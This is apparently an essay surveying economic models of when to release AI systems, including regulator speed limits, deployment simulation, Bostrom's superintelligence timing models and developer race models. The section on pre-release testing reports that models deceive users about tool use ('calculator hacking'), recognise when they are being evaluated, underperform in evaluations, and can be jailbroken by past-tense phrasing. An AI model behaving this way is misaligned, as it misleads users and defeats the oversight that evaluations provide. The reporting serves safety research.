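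The technology is either good or bad for society, and the gain or loss grows as the technology's level rises. The developer is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it does not bear all the harm or because it would take an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know how strong this bias is or what the developer is learning. It knows only that the developer is at least as well informed as it is.

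Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's level of use, and the developer may choose any level up to the cap without taxes or subsidies. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. For example, it might cap a service at 10 million users in the first quarter and raise the cap to 100 million in the second only if the first quarter's reports are reassuring.

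Their first theorem is that this rule has the best possible worst-case guarantee. For any rule, one can ask how badly society could do, in expectation, given the least favourable combination of what the developer wants and what it learns. No other rule has a higher minimum than the speed limit. The proof has two steps:

1. The developer may know nothing that the regulator does not. In that case no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that.
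2. Under the speed limit, no other developer leaves society worse off than this. One that always goes up to the cap follows the regulator's own plan. One that stays below it has seen something alarming or wants to keep the level low in case bad news arrives. Because the developer is keener to gamble than society, a reason that is strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society. Its restraint can only raise welfare.

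The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where it could replace the rest of the rule with one that is never worse for society and sometimes better. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Any rule that matches the guarantee must have the same caps and must not, on balance, penalise a developer for going up to them. The only alternatives reward the developer for getting closer to the cap. But once the developer has started towards the cap, the regulator would prefer to cancel the reward, because a developer with bad news would then stop sooner. Applying this argument backwards from the last period eliminates every rule except the plain cap.

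In an earlier model, the developer learns only by use, and a tax is a poor substitute for a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a danger they call weak optimism, in which the developer stays just confident enough to continue as long as no disaster happens, while a regulator with the same information would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with the level of development, this can continue so long that society's expected loss has no limit, whereas a hard cap ends it at a known point.

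### One developer and no race

The main limitation of the speed-limit theorems is that they involve a single developer. A cap controls the level of the technology only if nobody else can raise that level. If one company obeys a cap of 10 million users while a rival offers an equally capable model to a billion, society faces the dangers of the rival's model and loses some of the benefits of the capped one. The regulator would also learn from the rival's release, so its information would no longer depend only on the level it had allowed. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that the theorems cover this case.

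Even with one developer, securing a good worst case has drawbacks. A company that has privately established that its model is safe cannot go faster than the cap, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from a company that is merely confident. The theorems also assume that the developer never wants to go too slowly. A company that withheld a useful model to protect its other products would comply with the cap, but society would be worse off. The theoretical model also describes published weights better than a hosted service, because it assumes that the level can never fall.

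Time-consistency means only that a regulator that cares solely about welfare has no reason to drop the rule. A government could still give in to lobbying, or abandon its caps when it fears a foreign competitor. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also judge that the 2023 call for a six-month training pause was premature, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is some evidence for learning by use, but it does not prove that the risk was worth taking.

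### How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

Which of these models fits AI best depends on how much developers can learn before release. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared test-based forecasts with how later models behaved in ChatGPT. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about tool use.

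One of OpenAI's standard tests gives a new model prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The test predicted the right direction in 54 percent of them, little better than chance. These prompts help show how a model behaves under stress, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter a problem.

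OpenAI's alternative, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is to simulate the release. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, delete its last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often the result is bad. On the same cases, this method predicted the right direction 92 percent of the time. According to the paper, OpenAI has started using it before releases.

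The simulation was much less accurate at forecasting exact rates. In 11 of the 20 categories, its forecast for GPT-5.4 was better than the simple guess that nothing would change, but it was no better overall. That guess was hard to beat partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the guess in 8 of 11 cases.

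Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which better engineering might remove. They also found that a simulation would have exposed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This result is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common fault, found in hindsight by people who already knew it existed.

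Models can also tell that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. It reasoned openly about being evaluated in 1 to 27 percent of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, compared with about 0.02 percent of samples from real use. Simulated conversations came much closer to real ones on these measures. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will later, or hide what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experimenters have observed models underperforming in evaluations, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

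These results cover only part of what people do with AI, because the main study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the outside systems' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records, an AI judge could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

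The simulation is a form of learning by waiting, but it depends on learning by use, because OpenAI tested the next model on the public's conversations with the last one. When the researchers used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, their typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.75, and they identified the better behaved of two models only 64 percent of the time. A developer that kept several generations of models from the public would have to test the newest one on conversations with a much older one. Postponing one release therefore makes the next delay less informative, a drawback that economists miss when they treat the two kinds of learning as alternatives.

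### Which dangers a laboratory can find

Waiting can help developers most in learning what a model is able to do. Testers can ask it to plan the production of a pathogen or break into a practice network without putting anyone at risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These abilities could also cause some of the worst and least reversible harm, so delaying a release to test for them is especially useful. But an attacker may find a method that the testers missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

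Dangers that arise from how people respond to a model are much harder to find in advance. Gans argues that a laboratory can detect a technology's direct effects but not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making it easy to cheat, but over the years it may also give them new ways to learn. Ziosi and colleagues report that most assessments examine a single model rather than many interacting systems, and that few involve representative numbers of people. Better experiments could narrow this gap, but a trial with 1,000 students can't show what happens to exams when every student has the model. For such harms, a long delay without outside users has large downsides and teaches developers little, so a hosted release that the developer widens slowly is usually the better way to learn.

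Rare catastrophes are the hardest case, because neither method works well. Williams and colleagues give the example of a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing one, far below the two thirds that a test had to catch in the two-period example. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A popular service would encounter the failure soon after release, but it would then happen to real people. Developers can instead test conversations in which such failures are more likely, and correct for that selection when they estimate the true rate. They need some idea of which conversations to choose, however, and old conversations may not provide one if the danger comes from something that only the new model can do.

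## What delay costs and how long a delay can pay

In the two-period example, waiting meant losing one period's benefits. The *delay cost* of a real model includes both the benefits people lose and the harms the model could have prevented while the developer holds it back, and it is harder to determine. Some of these losses are small and temporary. A company that automates its invoices in June instead of May loses one month's savings. Others are permanent, as when a patient dies in May because the delay postponed the discovery of a drug until June.

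A delay can also lower incomes long after it ends. If a technology raised annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, introducing it a year late would leave incomes about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the delay, for as long as the fast growth continued. During the delay, people also remain exposed to dangers that the model might have reduced, such as disease, war and attacks on software that it could have helped defenders repair.

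Economists and philosophers have studied this trade-off most closely for *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field), where both the benefits and the dangers are largest. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might save most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

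### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose a developer uses a delay to make its model safer. It should wait another month as long as the expected harm removed by that month exceeds the month's delay cost:

[p(t) − p(t + 1)] × L > c(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that releasing the model in month t causes a disaster, L is the loss from the disaster, and c(t) is the expected benefit lost by waiting from month t to the next.

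In an invented example, a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 300 units, and each month of work before release halves that chance but gives up 1 unit of benefits. The first month removes 3 units of expected harm and the second removes 1.5, so both are worthwhile. The third would remove only 0.75, which is less than the benefits lost. The developer should therefore release the model after two months, although it still has a 0.5 percent chance of causing the disaster.

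If the work removes a constant fraction r of the remaining risk each month, the developer should release the model once

p ≤ c/(r × L)

The acceptable risk is therefore higher when delay does more harm, and lower when the possible loss is large or safety work is fast. Looking one month ahead is enough only if each month of delay reduces risk by less than the one before. If a decisive test takes three months, the first two may not reduce risk at all, and the developer has to compare the whole benefit of the test with the harm from all three months of delay.

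### Launching now or never

Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier work on the risk of human extinction, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, so launching it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette.

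In the simplest version, humanity must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death without it and m1 the risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. At a constant yearly risk m, people can expect to live 1/m more years, so never launching is worth q0/m0 and a successful launch is worth q1/m1. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

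x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent, even if life got no better. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if all 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

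The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years gives a limit of about 44 percent. Bostrom does not regard 97 percent as an acceptable risk, and his later versions of the model account for some of what this one omits.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

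In the next version, humanity can wait while researchers reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year. Suppose a launch now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that chance falls by 10 percent of its current value each year. At first, waiting adds life expectancy at a rate of almost 30 years per person for each year of delay. But each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year and missing an 80 percent chance of 1,400 more years. That lowers life expectancy by 28 years, or 27 after counting the year they live through while waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for only about eight months, after which the loss exceeds the gain.

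In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The second column below applies this formula, and the other columns give Bostrom's best delays for three starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
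| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the people who die during it. When progress is very fast, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, but this takes little time. Long delays make sense when progress is between these extremes, especially if the risk starts high.

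In this model, launching early can be the best choice even when it is dangerous. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, people would do best to launch immediately. This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a 3 percent discount rate they should wait 29 years, but if life after the launch were also twice as good, they should again launch at once.

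Bostrom also adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. With all three adjustments, a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year justifies a delay of 8.4 years, after which the launch would still have about a one in five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually a few years at most, which is true for much of the range but not for high risks that fall slowly. With the same adjustments, an 80 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year justifies waiting almost 32 years.

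### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. This is an argument for postponing the release of a finished system instead of pausing its development.

In one scenario, the system is ready today, and safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. The first two stages together cut the risk by almost half. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

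These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends. The recommendation to pause for months or a few years therefore depends mostly on Bostrom's guess about when safety progress will slow down. The reasons for expecting a slowdown are plausible, but the paper offers no data on when it would happen.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate from other causes during it. If the death rate doubled because weaker AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medical advances had already reduced the death rate to the level that superintelligence would bring, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

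Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly, then pause before using it fully. Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and safety work before completion reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. If humanity could speed up development, it would do best to build the system immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. So the prospect of a pause makes faster development more attractive. If developers hurried because they expected to pause, and competition then prevented the pause, they would launch the system sooner and without the safety work that justified hurrying.

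### A policy instead of a date

In the versions above, people know how dangerous the system is. In another version, Bostrom assumes the risk could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20 percent. A system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone usually fails, while systems with risks of 10 and 20 percent both usually pass.

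The best plan is now a rule for responding to the test results. If the system exists today and safety progress follows the stages above, the tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in the third stage is 10 percent a year instead of 5, the tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

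Expected welfare rises by 3.6 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second, where the lives saved by launching sooner outweigh the slightly higher risk. A fixed date makes safe and dangerous systems wait equally long, while a rule can allow a system that keeps passing to launch and hold back one that keeps failing. In the first case, a system with an initial risk of 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with an initial risk of 99 percent launches after 8.9 years. As in the two-period example, the gains depend on people acting on the results.

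### How a pause can go wrong

Even if a pause would be a good idea in principle, people may carry it out badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen:

- If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Poor rules may create paperwork without reducing the danger.
- Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes.
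- Computer chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances abruptly when the pause ends and society has had no time to adapt to weaker systems.
- A temporary moratorium may become permanent.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely these failures are, so the list does not show that pausing does more harm than good. One reader objected that many of the items describe unsuccessful pauses, and that a global pause could end when people agree that it is safe instead of on a fixed date. Most of the list is also about pauses in development rather than in release.

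A developer that postpones its own release avoids some of these problems, because it needs no new regulator and the delay loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. But the public may still face an abrupt jump in capability if the developer keeps training and then releases a much stronger model. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which limits how long any of them could wait alone.

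### Richer lives against longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious conclusions by concentrating on wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but might end humanity. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2024.) Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v(c) < g

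Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, more than the gain, so society should never start.

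In the first case, society should stop when people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How soon this happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Time using the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
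|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 2 or above, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. In Jones's calibration with γ at 2, people in the US today have 6 units of well-being a year and could never have more than 7, so they should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction, even if the AI would make them infinitely rich immediately.

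This conclusion changes if AI helps people live longer. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as in the same units as the years extinction would take away. So even cautious versions of the model can justify large risks if AI greatly reduces mortality. This largely explains the contrast with Bostrom, who assumes superintelligence could extend life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. A planner who expects AI to make people much richer but not much longer-lived should accept far less risk.

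### Whose lives count

The best timing differs even among people alive today. Old or sick people may not survive a long delay, and poor people have more to gain from abundance. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to those who are worse off favours an earlier launch. The opposite would follow if life after about 70 had little value, because young people would have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from a longer life. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age would no longer bring poor health. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most a month out of a year of life for excellent health.

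Counting future generations makes a far larger difference. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives throughout the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a great many of them. But extinction would prevent them all, so he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare no matter whose it is, should put safety before speed. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

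For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay was eight months. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year (an invented figure), the stopping rule gives a best delay of about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1 percent. If the chance from other dangers is 1 percent a year, the best delay is about eight years.

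People can prefer a long delay even if they care about more than humanity's survival. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the same case for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to protect future generations. Their best delay is 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent. They could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. But about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die during the delay, compared with less than 2 percent during an eight-month delay.

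### Objections to the 2026 paper

Critics have mostly attacked this narrow view of what people care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the forum discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Another commenter, habryka, argued that Bostrom's choice of values largely determines the answer, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's future for a tiny chance of immortality.

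Bostrom replied that counting only existing people might be part of a more plausible view, though it is not the correct view overall. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it, and the earlier papers did this for future generations. Bostrom also argued that governments usually put the interests of current citizens far above those of people in the distant future. Habryka countered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which seems right. Even a small concern for future people lengthened the delay from eight months to 11 years.

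In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had already answered a similar point from Kulveit, saying that someone can analyse a patient's options without deciding for the patient. But a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would also endanger everyone who had refused.

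Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of promoting acceleration in a way that lets him deny having recommended it. The paper does say that its analysis implies no particular policy. Kulveit had predicted that people would quote its conclusions without such qualifications. This fear soon gained some support when Jack Clark of Anthropic introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the line below mentioned a possible slowdown at the end (Clark, 2026).

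Some objections concern outcomes the model leaves out. In the forum discussion, cousin_it argued that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. Other readers wanted an estimate of how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom had modelled the effect of a medical breakthrough but not its probability, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

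### From superintelligence to an ordinary release

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event for simplicity, but expects the main considerations to apply to more gradual deployment too. The stopping rule applies to an ordinary new model, but most of the numbers do not. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 3.6 million in three weeks. A three-week delay would cause all those deaths only if the new model could have prevented them and nothing else could, and no ordinary release comes close to meeting that condition.

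Users also keep the models they already have, so during a delay they lose only the improvement. Suppose existing models provide 100 units of benefit a year and the new one would provide 110. Users would then lose about 0.6 units from a three-week delay. They would lose more if the delay also pushed back every later model by three weeks. Those later delays are more likely if the developer needs revenue or feedback from one model to build the next, and less likely if it keeps training while the public waits.

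The possible harm is usually smaller as well. A faulty coding assistant will not cause human extinction, and its developer can withdraw a hosted version. So even when society loses little by waiting, the delay is justified only if the extra weeks remove enough risk. In the stopping rule, r may be high for dangerous abilities that testers can find in a laboratory, and close to zero for harms that appear only in wide use.

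Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive soon after a system is finished, and this may be true of ordinary models too. If so, the first weeks of a delay are the easiest to justify. But a developer that has tested the model thoroughly during training may already be past those productive weeks by the planned release date.

Whose lives count matters a great deal in judging a short delay if the model has even a tiny chance of contributing to extinction, and matters less if the possible harm is limited and reversible. For someone who expects humanity to flourish for a billion years, a three-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 6 in 100 billion. No test can measure such a small change, and a delay could just as easily raise the probability by that much, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. On this view, the lost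 benefits hardly affect the decision, which depends almost entirely on how the delay changes what other people do.

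## Developers that fear a rival will release first

A developer that cares about everyone uses the right to wait whenever waiting helps society. In the two-period example, it compares 16 − 12 = 4 units from releasing now with 8 from waiting for the test. But a company may collect all the benefits of its model and bear only a share s of the harm. Releasing now is then worth 16 − 12s to the company and waiting is still worth 8, so it releases now whenever s is below two thirds. For example, a company that bears half the harm expects 10 units from releasing now, so it does, and society gets 4 units instead of 8 even though the company was free to wait.

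Companies do not collect all the benefits either, because users gain more than they pay. A company that receives a share c of the benefits releases now if s, the share of the harm it bears, is below two thirds of c. A company that receives half of the benefits will therefore wait if it bears at least a third of the harm.

Competition can make even a company that bears all the harm release too soon. Suppose the company would lose customers to a rival by waiting, and so keep only a share k of the later benefits. Waiting is then worth 8k and releasing now is worth 4, so the company releases now if k is below one half. Economists call this *preemption*, which means acting before the best moment for fear that someone else will act first. Competition and bearing only part of the harm reinforce each other. A company that bears 80 percent of the harm and has no rivals would wait, because waiting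 is worth 8 and releasing now is worth 16 − 9.6 = 6.4. With a rival, it releases now if it expects to lose more than a fifth of the later benefits by waiting.

### A disaster that would hit both rivals

Waiting is even less attractive if the rival's model is just as dangerous, because the company may then suffer the disaster even if it holds back its own model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. The first player to deploy it is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, both players lose D:

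leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player races once leading is worth more than following. The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the players race when V exceeds

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But the leader gains from deploying only when V exceeds a different threshold:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The table shows an invented case in which AGI is safe with probability 0.8, costs 10 to deploy and leaves the follower with nothing.

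| AGI must be worth more than | If D = 100 | If D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| for the players to race | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| for the leader to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| for the two players together to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

A larger disaster does not slow the race at all, and it widens the range in which racing is harmful. (Tan's printed condition for the region to exist does not follow from the two thresholds. When the follower gets nothing, any D above zero is enough.)

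The size of the disaster, D, matters again if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. A player that believes its own AGI is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7 gains 0.1 × D by going first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". With D at 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so this player would deploy even worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. A larger disaster makes it hurry more. Society gains from this haste if the player is right about both the risks and its rival's plans, but if both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

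One of Tan's remedies is to penalize only the leader. A penalty of 2D, or 200 in the first column, raises the racing threshold to 62.5, where the players gain together. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and expects the penalty to work best for disasters that people would survive. In the equations, the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, but under the written proposal, anyone who deploys without a safety certificate loses the deposit. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit, 40 would be enough. The other remedy is to share the prize. Giving the follower 40 percent of the value also raises the threshold to 62.5, and with equal shares nobody gains by being first.

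Even in this model, the racing threshold depends on the probability of disaster, though not on its size, so the claim that danger does not deter racers is too strong. If a near-disaster lowered both players' estimate of the probability that AGI is safe from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 25. The model also compares payoffs at a single moment, with the best deployment date left to later work, so it does not measure the value of waiting to learn.

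Tan's most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the player does not. In the suicide region, the leader's payoff is negative, so if both players held back, neither would gain by deploying first. Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way.

### Rivals that can watch each other

Some company leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each permanently stop development. If a firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, and trusts the rival to be rational, both can stop at a moderate level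 of danger. If firms learn this slowly and trust is low, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

In a second model, the same economists let firms speed up or pause at any time (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. When the hazard is low, firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when it is high, only keeping pace is an equilibrium. Contrary to Tan's result, greater danger therefore restrains the firms, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

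Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a firm that hides its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a drawback of postponing releases, since a developer that withholds a finished model also hides its progress. Restraint may also be harder to sustain for releases than for development. A firm that paused its research can resume when it sees a rival cheat, but it cannot be first to market once the rival has released.

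### How far competition brings a release forward

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models when two companies release their AI systems. Each system's quality after time t is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t). Its value to users equals its quality, and the harm it does to society is (1 − q)², so better systems are also safer. The first company to release gets 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. Both companies discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and the units are arbitrary.

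A company without a rival would release at 2.40, even though it ignores the harm. A planner who counted the harm would release at 2.64. With a rival, a company releases at the earliest date, t*, when being first is worth as much as being second at the best time:

0.7 × e^(−0.1t*) × q(t*) = 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × q(2.40)

The solution is a release date of t* = 0.38, when the model has reached only 32 percent of its potential quality, compared with 91 percent at 2.40. Welfare is −0.59 if both companies release at 0.38, 0.702 if they release at 2.40, and 0.705 if they release at the planner's date.

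Preemption, rather than harm to others, therefore causes almost all the loss in this example. The company with no rivals waits nearly long enough because the work that makes its model safer also makes it sell better. That is plausible for a model that gives wrong answers, but less so for one that helps people build weapons, since customers may not mind.

Small advantages can have large effects. By the same formula, if the first company got only 55 percent of the market, it would release at 1.05 instead of 2.40. If it kept 70 percent and its rivals shared the rest, it would release at 0.17 with two rivals and 0.11 with three. Qi concludes that concentrated markets are safer, but this assumes that the first company's share does not shrink as the number of rivals grows.

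Qi also says that both companies release at 0.38, but this is inconsistent with the model's payoffs. If they released together, each would get half the market for a poor AI model, worth 0.15, while waiting until 2.40 would be worth 0.21. One company should therefore release early and the other late, which roughly halves the loss to society.

Qi compares several policies and favours a minimum quality standard, which can achieve the planner's result. A tax equal to the harm moves the release to 0.78 and recovers 54 percent of the lost welfare. Credible promises to wait until 2.40 recover nearly all of it. Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, because companies must freeze a model when they submit it for review and will therefore submit it earlier, but the equations do not support this. A fixed wait reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same factor,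 so companies would submit at 0.38 as before and release the same model later.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also separates the effect of the contest for commercial leadership from that of each lab counting only its own share of the danger. In the model, three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and coordination if development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. Most of the rest comes from labs ignoring the danger to others. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only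 part of the way. The figures are illustrative because Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce an assumed racing speed.

### Quiet periods without a rival

Companies also have reasons to wait or release that have nothing to do with rivals. In Buhai's model of cheap patches and costly pivots, the state of a company's product drifts up and down at random. The company issues a patch when the state falls to a lower trigger and a pivot when it rises to an upper one. At each trigger,

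V(trigger) = V(target) − K

V is the company's value, K is the cost of the update, and the target is the state that the update produces. The company waits until the update would raise V by just enough to cover K.

In Buhai's model, the developer also decides how often to publish test results. Near the trigger for an update, it stops publishing for a short, announced period so that no new result suddenly changes buyers' opinions before the update. Buyers can also wait, and they adopt the product only once their opinion of it passes a cutoff. Buhai suggests testing the theory by counting companies' own announcements, which should become less frequent before a major release and increase sharply when it happens. Patches should cluster after a major release but not before it.

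Even a company with no rivals would have a lull followed by a burst of activity, so this pattern doesn't prove there is a race. But if there were a rival, an announced quiet period might start one, because the rival could take it as a sign that a major release was near and hurry to release first.

### Honest disagreement about the danger

A harmful release can happen even if no developer cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If they all follow their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best. Suppose five developers have the same harmful model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the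 chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent.

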